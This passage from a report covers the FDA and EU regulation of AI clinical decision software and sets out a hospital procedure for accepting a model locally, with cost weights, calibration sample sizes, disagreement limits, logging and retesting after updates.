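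Under this policy, the FDA can treat a probability more leniently than a diagnosis. It is lenient toward software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not if the prediction covers the next 24 hours, because the clinician would have too little time to review it. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list sepsis and stroke alerts as devices partly for the same reason. The FDA also warns that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Software that gives recommendations to patients is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of these products.

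The FDA may change how it treats generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that assesses risk by what the software does and the consequences of relying on a wrong output, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reports that the paper considers evaluating software somewhat as medicine evaluates clinicians, by testing the product as configured for users rather than the underlying model. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognize errors. The paper changes no rules, and the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The agency took comments until 19 October.

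The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. It applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, with a further deadline in August 2028. Their duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system wasn't postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and give the EU more time without fixing the Act.

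Software that counts as a medical device also comes under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which the European Commission proposed to reform in December 2025. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the proposal, with some changes. The committee's vote doesn't change the law. Since the AI Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply, a European hospital that wants to see a model's probabilities, assumed costs and test results should require them in its contract. It should also ask the supplier how the product is classified under both laws.

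### Accepting a model for local use

A hospital can turn the tests in the earlier sections into a procedure for deciding whether to use a model. Evidence supports the need for each step, but the thresholds for passing are largely a matter of judgement.

| Step | Evidence for it | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the costs in writing | Models act on unstated costs and follow stated ones unevenly | The costs, and who approves them |
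| Test on local cases | Calibration and deferral vary with the model, prompt and patients | How many cases are enough |
| Limit disagreement between probability and action | Some models often contradict their own probabilities | The limit, and what happens to a flagged case |
| Log both outputs and the clinician's decision | Clinicians miss errors, and their opinions influence models | Which cases to review, and how often |
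| Retest after each update | Versions and settings of one model behave differently | How large a change should stop its use |

The hospital should decide how much weight to give to each type of mistake and to deferral before anyone sees the test results, so that nobody can pick the weights that make the model look best. The written record should list the possible actions, these weights, the exact prompt, and the person who approved them.

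The test cases should be recent local patients whose diagnoses the hospital has confirmed, described in the same form that the model will receive in use. Suppose the model gives 100 of them a probability of disease of about 15%. If their true risk is 15%, chance alone could easily produce from 8 to 22 ill patients. A test of this size would usually detect a true risk of 30% but often miss one of 20%. The hospital therefore needs most of its cases near the thresholds, where an error of a few percentage points changes the action.

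To measure disagreement, the hospital uses its assigned losses to find the action with the lowest expected loss at each stated probability, then compares that action with the model's recommendation. The limit on disagreement should depend on how much expected loss it adds. With losses of 1, 4 and 0.5, clearing the man at 15% adds 0.1, while clearing a patient at 45% adds 1.3. As an illustration, a hospital might accept an average added loss of 0.02 per patient and require a clinician to review any case that adds more than 0.5. Even if 300 test cases contain no serious disagreement, the true rate could be about 1%, or 30 patients in 3,000.

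When a model's recommendation conflicts with its probability, software shouldn't automatically replace the recommendation, because the probability may be wrong. The clinician should see both and record which one the diagnosis later supported.

Once the model is deployed, the hospital should log the model's version, the prompt, the probability, the recommendation, the costs in use at the time, the clinician's decision and the eventual diagnosis. For a random sample of patients, perhaps one in ten, the clinician should also record an opinion before seeing the model's output. The hospital can then count how often the output changed a right decision to a wrong one, or the reverse, as Cheng and colleagues did with exam questions.

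After an update, the hospital should rerun the saved test cases and compare the answers one by one. If 12 of 300 recommendations change, a clinician can read all 12. Some will differ only by chance, so the hospital should rerun those cases before attributing the changes to the update. Saved cases can show that a model has changed but not how it handles new kinds of patient, so each retest should include some recent cases. The supplier needs to announce updates in advance and keep the old version running until the hospital has finished testing. Few hospitals can insist on this unless it is in the contract.
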